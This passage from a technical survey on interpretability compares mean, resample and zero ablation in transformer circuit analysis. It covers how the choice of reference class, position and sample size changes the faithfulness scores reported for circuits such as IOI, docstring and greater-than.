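The choice of class has the opposite effect on tests of sufficiency. If the circuit contains only the name component and the researcher ablates the other two, the remaining margin is 3.2 with general text (53% faithfulness), 4.2 with general text at the same position (70%), 5.4 with task prompts of all templates (90%), and 6 with task prompts of the same template (100%). A reference class that shares more with the prompt makes fewer components appear necessary and small circuits appear more complete, because the replacement values supply what the ablated components would have contributed.

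In this example the drops are additive, so the researcher can ablate components one at a time and sum the drops to get the joint effect. Real components interact, so this sum can be wrong. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated GPT-2 small's three main name-copying heads together with eight of their backups on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

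### Narrower classes and the distance to the replacement

In the example, the replacement values came closer to the original activations as the class narrowed. This holds on average for any class and any way of dividing it, provided each prompt gets the mean of its own part.

Take a class $R$ and divide it into parts. Part $j$ contains a share $p_j$ of the members and has the mean $\mu_j$. For a member $x$ of part $j$, we can write the distance to the broad mean in two steps:

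$$a(x) - \mu_R = (a(x) - \mu_j) + (\mu_j - \mu_R).$$

Now square both sides and average over the part. The cross term is $2(a(x) - \mu_j) \cdot (\mu_j - \mu_R)$, and it averages to zero because the members' distances from their own mean cancel. Averaging over all the parts gives the law of total variance,

$$\text{Var}_R = \sum_j p_j \text{Var}_j + \sum_j p_j \lVert \mu_j - \mu_R \rVert^2,$$

where each variance is the average squared distance of a group's members from the group's mean. The left side is the average squared replacement distance with the broad class, and the first sum on the right is the same quantity with the narrower ones. The last sum can't be negative, so subdividing a class can't raise the average squared replacement distance. It leaves the distance unchanged only if all the parts have the same mean. Forecasters gain from narrower reference classes for the same mathematical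 reason, with squared error in place of squared distance.

The rule also holds for resample ablation, but the distances are larger. The average squared distance from an activation $a(x)$ to a random draw is

$$\lVert a(x) - \mu_R \rVert^2 + \text{Var}_R,$$

which comes to twice the variance when we average it over all members of the class. A drawn value is therefore about 1.4 times as far away as the mean, measured by the square root of the average squared distance. The mean is in fact the closest constant by this measure. Li and Janson add that if the model's output were linear in the activation, with weights independent of it, the mean would also be the constant that changed the output least. They note that most models are far from linear, and that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor substitute.

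Narrowing the reference class can move an individual prompt's activation further from its replacement value, even when it reduces the average squared distance across prompts. Suppose a broad class contains four prompts with activations 2, 8, −1 and −1, and is split into one narrower class with the first two prompts and another with the last two. The broad mean is 2, and the mean of the first narrower class is 5. If the score equals the activation, ablating the component for the prompt with activation 2 leaves the score unchanged with the broad mean but raises it by 3 with the narrow mean. Across all four prompts, the average squared distance still falls from 13.5 to 4.5.

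The proof also assumes that the evaluation prompts are the members of the class. If a researcher evaluates IOI prompts but takes replacements from three-name sentences, the average squared distance includes the squared gap between the two sets' means. Narrowing the reference class can increase that gap.

A shorter distance doesn't guarantee a smaller effect. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used 50,000 images to try to separate the size of a replacement from its content in image classifiers. They treated mean ablation as adding the vector $\mu_R - a(x)$ to the residual stream. For comparison, they shuffled that vector's coordinates, giving a vector with the same length but no relation to what the block had computed, and added it at the same place.

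In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention with another kind of sequence-processing block, the real and shuffled vectors did almost the same damage, with average accuracy differences between −0.044 and 0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention for this purpose, the real vectors lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones. Part of this contrast arises because ablating a single MambaVision block does little damage with either kind of vector. MambaVision's attention blocks were also several times more sensitive than its other blocks to a change of the same relative size. For some components, a high importance score may therefore mainly reflect a replacement far from the original activation or a sensitive location. Changing the reference set would then change the score without revealing anything about the information the component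 carries.

### When the score is curved

Mean and resample ablation agree exactly in the linear case. They differ when the score is curved, meaning that its slope changes with the activation. For a component with a single number as its activation, we can approximate the score near the mean as

$$f(a(r)) \approx f(\mu_R) + f'(\mu_R)(a(r) - \mu_R) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\mu_R)(a(r) - \mu_R)^2.$$

If we average over $R$, the middle term vanishes because the distances from the mean cancel, and what remains is

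$$\text{average score over draws} - \text{score at the mean} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\mu_R)\,\text{Var}_R.$$

The expected gap between resample ablation and mean ablation is about half the second derivative times the variance in the reference set. For a vector, this product becomes a sum over all pairs of coordinates of the second derivative times the covariance. The reference set therefore affects resample ablation through both its mean and its spread, so two classes with the same mean give the same result under mean ablation but can give different results under resampling. Replacing the activation with the average of $n$ random members makes the expected gap from mean ablation about $1/n$ as large as it is for a single draw.

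Suppose the model chooses between two names and the activation $v$ equals its logit difference. The log probability of the correct name is then $-\ln(1 + e^{-v})$, which has a second derivative of −1/4 at $v = 0$. If half the reference set has an activation of 1 and half has −1, mean ablation sets $v$ to 0 and gives a log probability of −0.693, while resample ablation gives −0.813 on average. The gap is −0.120, close to the −0.125 that the formula predicts. With activations of 3 and −3, the gap is −0.86 and the formula predicts −1.13, so the approximation gets worse as the spread grows.

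The sign of the gap between resample and mean ablation depends on the score as well as the model. Suppose that, for a given model, half the values in the reference set are −1 and half are −5, so their mean is −3. Measured by log probability, resampling does more harm than using the mean (an average of −3.16 against −3.05). Measured by plain probability, it does less harm, because the correct name has an average probability of 14% under resampling and 5% under the mean.

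Many researchers score an ablated model by its KL divergence from the full model, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. KL divergence is convex in the ablated model's logits, so its average over several sets of logits is at least as large as its value at their average. If the logits depended linearly on the activation, resampling would therefore always do at least as much damage on average as mean ablation. Li and Janson used this score on IOI and found that resampling typically did more damage than mean ablation, which fits this pattern.

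They illustrate the extreme case with an imaginary classifier with two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, which have different correct labels. The classifier relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible output would give each label a probability of one half, for a KL divergence of about 0.69. But if we run the classifier on $x$ with the component's activation from $x'$, it puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the divergence is infinite.

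### Averaging and drawing in tests of circuits

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared mean and resample ablation on three published circuits in GPT-2 small, a four-layer model without MLPs, and Pythia-2.8B, all far smaller than current models. The researchers ablated either components or edges. An edge connects one component to a later one, so ablating it changes what the later component receives, while other components still receive the original activation.

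For the IOI circuit, mean ablation and resample ablation both used activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's faithfulness was systematically lower with resample ablation. The difference was statistically significant for component ablation ($p = 10^{-5}$) but not for edge ablation. A linear model would have given no difference in either case, so the result for components is evidence that curvature matters on this task.

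Faithfulness also varied widely between prompts, which the averages did not show. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers arise from dividing by the full model's logit difference on a prompt where it is close to zero. Wang and colleagues had avoided this problem by dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the two ratios is 538%.

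The docstring circuit completes a description of a Python function by naming the next undescribed parameter. Its discoverers tested it by resampling components. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit gave far more correct answers under mean ablation than under resample ablation. They concluded that the discoverers might have trusted the circuit less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had mean-ablated them.

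Their sports experiment shows why resampling can reduce accuracy so much. Pythia-2.8B had to say whether a named athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When the researchers mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about 33% of the time, the rate for random guessing. When they resampled instead, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%. They explain that each replacement came from an athlete in a different sport, so it added a signal for a specific wrong answer. A mean over athletes in all three sports doesn't favour a specific wrong answer. The 0% score doesn't refute the researchers who discovered the circuit, because they only wanted to find where the model recalls the sport.

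That score depends on the reference class as much as on the use of draws. If the replacement athletes had come at random from all three sports in equal numbers, one in three would have played the same sport as the athlete in the prompt. A model that reported the replacement's sport would then also have scored about 33%. The researchers got 0% because they had excluded athletes who played the correct sport from the reference class.

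A single resample ablation may be far off, but the average over many draws approaches the expected result over all possible draws. Mean ablation does not approach it as the reference set grows, because the gap of half the second derivative times the variance remains. In an online discussion of these results, one reader suggested that both methods approximate the expected result with little compute. For mean ablation, the approximation is good only where the score is nearly linear over the range of the reference activations, which we cannot assume when most of the network is ablated.

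### Later comparisons

Newer experiments confirm that the choice can matter a great deal, but draws aren't always harsher than the mean. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) returned to the docstring task with a method that trains a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. Its circuits worked when the replacements came from matched prompts. Under mean ablation, one circuit in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The mean did more harm here, whereas it did less harm to the original docstring circuit. Matched prompts share almost everything with the original, so their activations can supply information that an average over varied prompts leaves out. Circuits from models without this training were similarly sensitive when the test ablated a comparable share of the edges. Those that withstood other replacements generally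 kept most of the network.

Gao and colleagues found something similar with their models of Python code. Good scores were easier to get when the replacement came from a paired prompt than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. In one task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so the replacement supplied the name and the test did not measure the part of the circuit that copies it. They also tried part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that resamples activations from inputs that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable, and found it much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Whether resampling was easier or harder to satisfy than mean ablation therefore depended on the class of inputs it drew from.

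*Beyond Importance* (2026) compares four sources of replacement activations while keeping everything else the same. It swaps in activations from each source on 500 factual prompts and computes an index of how much the swaps affect the output.

| Source of the replacement | MLP layer 0 | Attention layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt from the same task | 0.181 | 0.044 |
| Random prompt from the same task | 0.202 | 0.048 |
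| IOI prompt | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Random noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |

For the attention layer, taking replacement activations from IOI prompts instead of random factual prompts raised the index by almost three quarters, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. For the MLP layer, the same change made no clear difference. One explanation is that the attention layer's output contains something shared by factual prompts but absent from IOI prompts, so only the IOI replacements remove it. The effect of a broader class therefore has to be measured separately for each component. Noise had the smallest effect at both sites, which suggests that much of a real activation's effect comes from the particular information it inserts.

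Sometimes the choice of ablation method does not change the measured result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had picked up a rule from examples in its prompt, to add one to the result of every sum. Ablating the heads responsible reduced accuracy on the rule to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary sums to 100%, whether the replacement was zeros, a mean over 100 ordinary sums, or values specific to each prompt. Accuracy only records which answer ranks first, so it may have hidden differences in the strength of the three ablations. The same may be true of Oskin's necessity test, which found almost no difference between means and draws but recorded only whether the prediction changed.

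*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps a set of heads fixed and tests how the reported effect depends on the replacement, without assuming that a unique circuit exists regardless of the replacement.

### Worst-case draws

Resampling also produces a separate result for every draw, so it can measure variation that mean ablation can't. In the linear case, the variance of these results for a single prompt is the variance of $w \cdot a(r)$ over the reference set. A circuit can therefore score well on average and still fail badly with some replacements, especially if the class is broad.

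uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such failures in the IOI and docstring circuits and in a circuit for the greater-than task. In that task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and should choose a later year. For each task they took 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, combined them into a million pairs, and ablated everything outside the circuit. They scored each pair by the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit.

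They then repeated the test with matched pairs of prompts. For IOI, both prompts had the same place and object. For docstrings, only the parameter names differed. For greater-than, both prompts had the same event and century.

| Task | Average, free pairs | Worst, free pairs | Average, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
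| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the full model were certain of a token, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean 0.6%. For IOI, that is the difference between a moderately accurate circuit and a useless one, and it comes entirely from whether the replacement prompt had the same place and object.

The researchers preferred the free pairs. In the published account of the IOI circuit, the model finds the right name without using the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't hurt. But they may still affect the probabilities of other words the full model considers, such as "the" and "her", and KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. The free pairs therefore test whether the circuit reproduces all the model's predictions, a stronger claim than that it picks the right name.

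The worst cases often shared a replacement. In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the replacement came from the same function, which had a parameter called "file". Each time, the circuit's top prediction was "file", although the original prompt had no such parameter. In five of the ten worst IOI pairs, the replacement came from the same sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. In a mean over all 1,000 replacement prompts, each prompt's activations would have had a weight of only one thousandth.

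Other failures depended on the prompt under test. The IOI circuit did especially badly on sentences about giving someone a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. For the greater-than circuit, the worst pairs combined a late year such as 1694 with a replacement ending in 01. Few endings are possible after 94 but almost all are possible after 01, so the replacement pushed the circuit towards a much wider range of answers. Its top answer still matched the full model's in all ten of the worst cases.

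For IOI and docstrings, matching lowered the averages far more than the extremes. The worst matched IOI pair was more than 15 standard deviations above the average, while the worst free pair was between five and six above. In many of the bad matched cases, the circuit confidently repeated the name of the person giving the object.

Reporting such extremes requires enough draws to find them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent pairs are enough to be 95% sure that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This gives an upper bound for all but the worst 1% of pairs, but doesn't limit how bad those can be.

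## General text, task data, and task data with the answer removed

A researcher who wants typical activations first has to choose which texts to run through the model. These can be general text, prompts for the task under study, or task prompts altered to have no right answer. In each case, mean ablation preserves what the reference texts have in common and removes what varies between them.

### How much of a signal an average keeps

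Most properties of a text are neither constant in a reference set nor absent from it. Suppose a component outputs $a_1$ on texts that have some property, such as a repeated name, and $a_0$ on texts that don't. If a share $q$ of the reference set has the property, the average activation is

$$\mu_R = q\,a_1 + (1-q)\,a_0.$$

Mean ablation then changes the activation by

$$\mu_R - a_1 = -(1-q)(a_1 - a_0)$$

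on a text with the property, and by

$$\mu_R - a_0 = q\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

on a text without it.

If every reference text has the property, $q$ is 1, and ablation changes nothing on texts that have it but inserts the full signal into texts that lack it. If no reference text has the property, ablation removes the signal from texts that have it and changes nothing on the rest. With an even mix, every activation moves to the midpoint between the two values. Real components respond to many properties at once and by degrees, but this simple case is enough to predict most of what ablation preserves with each reference set.

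### General text

Gao and colleagues averaged activations over all of their models' training data. Their models are transformers in which most weights are fixed at zero (about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest), so each neuron connects to only a few others. They wrote 20 tasks in Python, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=" accordingly.

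For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They built circuits from single neurons and channels, which are much finer units than attention heads and MLP layers. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average over the training data, so its value was the same on every prompt and at every token position. At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well.

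The researchers also ran the converse test, ablating the few units in each circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. The loss on the task rose sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, relative to an average over Python code.

This reference class makes a circuit include steps that don't distinguish between the two answers. In one version of the set-or-string task, the variable is always called "current". An attention head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token where the program creates the set or string. At the end of the prompt, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token and retrieve the variable's type. An average over task prompts at that token would supply the name, as paired prompts do, so the circuit could leave out the copying. Python code in general seldom has a variable called "current" in that place, so an average over it would not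 supply the name, and the circuit has to include the copying.

The same reasoning applies to recognising the format. An average over all Python code contains little information that a closing quotation mark comes next, so the circuit has to supply it if the score compares the correct token with the whole vocabulary rather than only with the other quotation mark. These models also have a built-in table of which tokens tend to follow which, whose entries are added directly to the logits. Pruning leaves this table intact, so every circuit has whatever information about the format is available from the last token alone, without having to compute it.

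An average over general text keeps whatever is constant across that text. For example, one attention head in the string-closing circuit finds the opening quotation mark using a query (the vector that determines which tokens a head attends to) that seems to be the same on all text. Fixing this query at a constant value raised the model's loss on general Python code by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, almost six times as much.

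### General text compared with zeros

In an online discussion of the study by Miller and colleagues, one of the study's authors recommended zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision should be taken as given. A reader objected that a mean over web text should work as well as zeros for including the decision, and that "mean ablation" is underspecified without a named dataset. The author agreed.

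Zeros and general-text means may remove the same information about a task, but they lead to different circuits. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' method on three simple tasks in English. At the same loss, zeros usually gave much smaller circuits than means over the training data. A circuit for matching "he" or "she" to the gender of a name needed about 10 units with zeros and, according to Drori, about 100 with means.

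The smaller circuits were not more faithful. Drori invented a nonsense task in which "is" should follow a sentence opening about a man and "when" should follow one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that followed this rule with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned it. The search can therefore assemble a behaviour from parts that the model uses for other things. Drori used zero ablation for all of this because it gave smaller circuits, but in hindsight thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful ones.

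These results bear on an argument by Gao and colleagues for mean ablation. The developers of causal scrubbing had objected that mean ablation can put the model into unnatural states, change its score unpredictably and remove variation that it needs. Gao and colleagues reply that an unnatural state matters only if the circuit depends on units outside it. Even then, they expect the unnatural state to harm performance much more often than it helps, so mean ablation would make a circuit look worse than it is. They rely on the necessity test to limit the problem of removing needed variation.

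The claim that unnatural states mostly do harm is plausible for units picked at random. It is less convincing when an algorithm tries many combinations of units and keeps the best-scoring ones, because it will find the exceptions. For example, a reader of Drori's post suggested that the search can ablate very important units whose effects cancel out.

Drori found another exception. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, and the model's final rescaling step then enlarges what is left, so even a small contribution towards the correct answer becomes a large one. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its full-model values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Ablating with a general-text mean might shrink the stream less than ablating with zeros, but the method doesn't guarantee that this problem is avoided.

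Another of Drori's findings would probably also hold under mean ablation. In the full model, a head attended strongly to the name in the sentence, but in the pruned model it attended to all tokens equally. The pruning had removed the keys, the vectors a head uses to tell tokens apart. If every key is frozen at the same average, the head can't tell tokens apart either, so its attention is also uniform. The pruned circuit still worked because the values the head read were close to zero at every token except the name, a shortcut that the full model didn't use.

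### Task prompts and three-name prompts

Wang and colleagues wanted to know only how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, so ablating with a mean over general text would have removed too much information. A mean over IOI prompts would have removed too little, because every IOI prompt repeats one of its names and the model uses that repetition to find the answer.

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some attention heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before and write the position of its first occurrence into the residual stream. At the last token, a second group of heads uses this information to stop the name-copying heads from attending to "John". The name-copying heads then attend to "Mary" and output it.

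Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so $q$ is 1 and averaging over these prompts would preserve that signal. The researchers therefore used prompts with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", which have the same grammar but no repeated name and no single right answer. The table shows how each reference set affects the information the model needs.

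| Information | General text | IOI prompts | Three-name prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next | Mostly removed | Kept | Kept |
| This name is a repeat | Mostly removed | Kept | Removed |
| Where the repeated name first occurred | Removed | Kept if the names always come in the same order | Removed |
| Which name is correct | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The third row implies that the heads that detect repetition can appear unnecessary even though the model relies on them. Suppose that every prompt in an IOI reference set mentions the indirect object first, as the example does. The average activation of these heads then encodes that the repeated name was second. If a researcher inserts this average into a new prompt, the later heads can still avoid the second name, copy the first one and get the right answer. If half of the reference prompts have the names in the other order, the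 average favours neither position.

At the position where an IOI prompt repeats a name, a three-name prompt has a new one, so the average over three-name prompts is the activation typical of a name that hasn't occurred before. Inserting this average removes the repetition signal and also gives later heads evidence against a repetition. General text contains some repeated names, so its average would lie between the values for repeated and new names, usually closer to the value for new names.

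Miller and colleagues describe a case where the correct circuits were known in advance, because a compiler had set the weights of tiny transformers to carry out specified programs. An earlier study had defined each correct circuit by the edges needed under zero ablation, but had tested circuit-finding algorithms that resampled activations from other task inputs. Some of the information the program needs is the same in every input, so the resampled activations still supplied it and the algorithms left out the edges that carry it.

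Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits with resampling and made two of the three algorithms ablate edges instead of components. All three algorithms then recovered these circuits perfectly. Because the program was known throughout, this is good evidence that a circuit found with task data can leave out working parts whose output doesn't vary.

### How many prompts to average

Averaging activations removes the variation between texts only if the average covers enough of them. In an average over $n$ independent prompts, the information specific to each prompt is weighted by $1/n$, and the average has a standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single activation. With four prompts, half of the original standard deviation remains.

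Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the IOI circuit rose with the number of three-name prompts in the average. An average over about four prompts reproduced the 87% that Wang and colleagues had reported. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while a larger one only removes information. They noticed that a public version of the code divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates. If the original code did the same, each average covered far fewer prompts than Wang and colleagues intended. The reported figure thus seems to depend on the size of the sample used to represent the reference class, as well as on the class itself.

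### Balanced task data

A model can also do different things with prompts for the same task. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked it whether each was correct. To find which token positions carry the model's judgment, they replaced the entire residual stream at one position and layer, rather than a single component's output, with an average.

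Their reference set had 200 trials, none of which they used for testing. It contained 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the model had accepted half of each group and rejected the other half. They balanced the set so that the average would not favour any outcome.

A random sample would have been far from balanced. The model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, and it accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It therefore accepted about 91% overall, and a random set of 200 would have contained only about three correct answers that it had rejected. If the activation had one value for acceptance and another for rejection, replacing it with the average over such a set would move it by 9% of the distance between those values on accepted answers, but by 91% on rejected ones. The balanced average moves it by 50% on both. But a balanced set is typical only of an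 artificial mix of trials, in which a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

Balancing should protect the researchers' log-probability measure more than their other measure, $d'$. The first is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a one-sided average would shift it directly. The second compares how often the model accepts correct answers with how often it accepts wrong ones, and is zero when the model cannot tell them apart. A replacement that pushed the model towards "yes" by the same amount on every trial would raise both rates and, in the standard model behind $d'$, leave $d'$ unchanged.

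Without ablation, $d'$ was 1.17. Ablating the line break after the answer changed it by at most 0.062 at any layer, while ablating the last token of the answer lowered it to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 with only the answer token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated. The line break evidently carries some of the same information as the answer token, but its contribution shows only when the answer token is ablated too.

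Kumaran and colleagues add that even a balanced average doesn't put the model into a neutral state. They compare it to averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which doesn't produce a vector for "mediocre". The midpoint between acceptance and rejection need not represent uncertainty and may not correspond to any judgment.

### Averages over grammatical sentences only

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a one-sided reference set. They studied seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters with a benchmark that covers 67 grammatical phenomena. Each phenomenon has 1,000 sentence pairs, and each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly altered, ungrammatical version of it. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

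For each phenomenon, the researchers used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units in the residual stream whose activations differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these units and tested the model on the other half. For mean ablation, they averaged over the last tokens of the grammatical sentences only, to give each unit the value it typically has when a sentence is grammatical.

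| Replacement | Drop in accuracy, selected units | Drop in accuracy, random units |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| Mean over grammatical sentences | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

In the formula, $q$ is 1 for grammaticality, so the ablation should change little on grammatical sentences and make the rest of the model process ungrammatical ones as if they were grammatical. The score depends only on which sentence of a pair is more probable, which reduces the importance of this asymmetry. In a linear model with the same weights for both sentences, the inserted value would cancel out, so zeros or an average over ungrammatical sentences would have given the same accuracy.

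The researchers compared the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation. The correlation between them was 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the seven models, 0.766 in Gemma, and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They attribute the close agreement in the five models to mean activations of about 0.0001 or less, which made replacing an activation with the mean practically the same as replacing it with zero. In GPT-2 XL, the means were often well away from zero.

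The near-perfect correlations are therefore weak evidence that the result holds under different kinds of ablation, because in those five models the researchers ran almost the same experiment twice. A mean near zero may also not be a typical value. The researchers selected units by the size of their activations, ignoring sign, and a unit that alternates between large positive and large negative values can average close to zero even if it never outputs a value near zero.

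The results for random units are harder to explain. Mean ablation reduced accuracy more than three times as much as zero ablation, although a unit's mean is usually closer to its activations than zero is. If switching methods hardly affected the five models with near-zero means, Gemma and GPT-2 XL must account for nearly all of the extra loss, about 29 points between them.

One possible reason is that the researchers may have used the same number for every unit, since they describe the average as a mean over the activations of "all units in all layers". That number would have been typical of few units. It would have been an average over units as well as sentences, a much broader class than the stated aim requires. Another possibility is that an average over last tokens was unsuitable for earlier positions.

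### An induction feature in Gemma-2-2B

In May 2026, one person posted a small spare-time study of induction in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, the model predicts B when A occurs again. The author used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. One of these features responded strongly to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase.

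To find which attention head drove this feature, the author ablated each head in layer 12 separately on 2,000 probe sequences. Each probe consisted of a random beginning, the tokens A and B, a short gap, and A again. For mean ablation, the author averaged each head's output over the same kind of probes.

| Head ablated | Change in the feature with zeros | Change in the feature with the mean |
|---|---|---|
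| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 looked like the main source of the feature, and the author had half written up that result before trying mean ablation. No head then appeared to drive the feature. The author attributes the first result to the zeros, because the model never received a head output of exactly zero in training and may respond to one unpredictably.

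A rival reading is that zero ablation correctly identified head 3 as a source of the feature, and mean ablation missed this. Every probe repeats a token, so a signal that a token has been repeated is constant across the reference set. If head 3 supplies that signal, its average over the probes still contains it, and mean ablation leaves the feature active. This reading is an inference from how mean ablation works, and the author did not test it.

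This reading fits the earlier result for linear scores, where mean ablation has no average effect if the reference set and the evaluation set are the same. The score here was the feature's activation on the probes, and the path from the heads to the feature is short because the autoencoder reads the residual stream at the end of the heads' layer. If this path is nearly linear, the right-hand column would have been close to zero whatever the heads contribute.

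One detail in the author's code is a reason not to treat this as settled. The code inserts one average vector at every token position. If that vector was averaged over all positions, including the random beginnings, few of the tokens were repeats and the average contained little of the signal, so mean ablation should have weakened the feature. The rival reading therefore holds only if the average was taken mainly where tokens repeat.

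Ablating head 6 also lowered another feature, related to parallel phrasing, by about 30% with both zeros and the mean, so mean ablation over these probes can have a large effect. This could be because that feature is active on only some of the probes. The head's output would then vary within the reference set, and removing that variation can lower the feature's average activation because a feature can't fall below zero.

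A different reference set could separate the two explanations. One could average head 3's output at the final token of sequences that match the probes but have no repeated token, then insert this average into the probes. If the feature falls by about half, head 3 supplies a signal that all the probes share. If it barely changes, the drop under zero ablation came from the zeros themselves. Resampling from other probes, which the author suggests as the next comparison, wouldn't settle the question because every probe contains a repeated token.

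A further control would test the author's explanation directly. Zero's distance from the head's mean equals the length of the mean, so adding a random vector of that length to the mean would give a replacement that is equally far away but doesn't specifically remove the repetition signal. If the feature still fell by more than half on average over many such vectors, distance from the mean would be enough to explain the result with zeros.

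## Same position and same token

Each text in a reference set has one activation per token, so after choosing the texts, a researcher still has to decide which tokens count as comparable. The researcher can pool all of them, or use only tokens at the same position, only occurrences of the same token, or only tokens that match in both respects.

### One average or one for each position

Write $a_t(x)$ for a component's activation at position $t$ of text $x$. The per-position mean $\mu_t$ averages this over the reference texts, and the pooled mean $\bar\mu$ averages $\mu_t$ over all positions. Every activation then splits into three parts:

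$$a_t(x) = \bar\mu + (\mu_t - \bar\mu) + (a_t(x) - \mu_t).$$

The middle term depends only on the position. Ablation with the per-position mean removes only the last term, while ablation with the pooled mean also removes the middle term. Resampling from a random position inserts the middle term from another position, so later components may process the token as if it were at that position.

For example, suppose a component outputs the position number in texts of ten tokens. At the third token the per-position mean is 3, so ablating with it changes nothing and the component appears unnecessary. The pooled mean is 5.5, and a random draw might be 9. Wang and colleagues used per-position means for the IOI task, while Gao and colleagues used pooled means for their Python models.

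GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so its components have direct access to position. Most newer open models instead use rotary encoding, which makes the match between two tokens depend directly only on the distance between them. Per-position means may still be useful in these models, because absolute position still affects attention, as Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* After they allowed for distance, absolute position explained an extra 25% to 31% of the variation in attention scores at the first five positions in three models, but only about 1% between positions 50 and 100.

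They say the effect arises because early tokens have fewer tokens to attend to and because the residual stream itself varies with position. The choice between pooled and per-position means probably matters most for short prompts, which consist largely of early positions.

### The first token

In many models, a few numbers in the residual stream at the first token are far larger than any others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call these massive activations. On short sentences, LLaMA2-7B had at most four of them among about 40,000 numbers. The largest was around 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, whatever that token is. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur at the first full stop or line break.

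Later tokens also attend disproportionately to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), the usual view is that massive activations cause attention sinks. Before each attention layer, the model divides the stream by its overall size. At the first token, a few huge numbers determine that size, so the division shrinks everything else almost to zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that this leaves a nearly constant vector, which allows attention sinks to form.

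Sun and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them once, in the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text) and average accuracy on five question sets.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
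| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their own mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

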